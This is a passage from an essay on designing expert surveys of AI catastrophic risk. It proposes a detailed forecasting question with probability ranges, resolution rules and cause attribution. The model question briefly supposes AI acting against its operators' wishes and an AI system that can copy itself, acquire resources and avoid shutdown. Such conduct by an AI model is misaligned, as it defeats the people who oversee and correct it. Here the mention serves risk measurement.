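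False precision is most dangerous after publication, when journalists and campaigners repeat one figure without its range. Organisers can reduce this danger by rounding their results and putting the lowest and highest answers in the same sentence as the combined estimate.

### A model question beside the GRPS item

The right-hand column below is a complete question for a panel answering in January 2027. Respondents give each probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X", because their answers may depend heavily on the format.

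| | GRPS item | Model question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | What is the probability that an event, or a chain of linked events within 12 months, will kill at least one million people who would not have died without the use or actions of an AI system? |
| Period | The next two years; the next ten years | Answer for 1 February 2027 to 31 December 2028, and again for 1 February 2027 to 31 December 2036. |
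| Policy | No stated assumption | Answer first for the world as you expect it to develop. Then assume that governments and AI companies add no safety measures to those in force on 1 February 2027. |
| Answer | Likely severity, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | For each case, give the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and your best guess, both as a percentage and as "1 in X". |
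| Parts | None | If such an event happens by the end of 2036, how likely is it that the main cause will be (a) people using AI to do harm, (b) AI acting against its operators' wishes, or (c) an accident or another cause? Your answers must add up to 100%. |
| Indicator | None | How likely is an independent evaluator to find by 31 December 2028 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? What would your ten-year probability be if this happens, and if it does not? |
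| Reasons | None | What is the main reason for your best guess, and what evidence would change it most? |
| Other panels | None | What will the median ten-year best guess of each other panel be? |
| Resolution | None | Five judges, whom the organiser names before the survey, will decide by majority within a year of each deadline, using published estimates of deaths. |

This question is too long to ask about 33 risks, and it covers only deaths, so financial losses and loss of control would need separate questions. But the Forum already assigns risks to respondents at random in another part of its survey, so it could give a random tenth of respondents the long question about AI after they have scored the ordinary item.

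The same people would then have answered both ways, so the Forum could see what they mean by a severity score. If many respondents who rated AI's two-year severity 6 or 7 gave the million-death event a probability far below 1%, they might be rating how bad such an event would be if it happened, or thinking of harms that kill few people. Their written reasons would help the Forum tell which.
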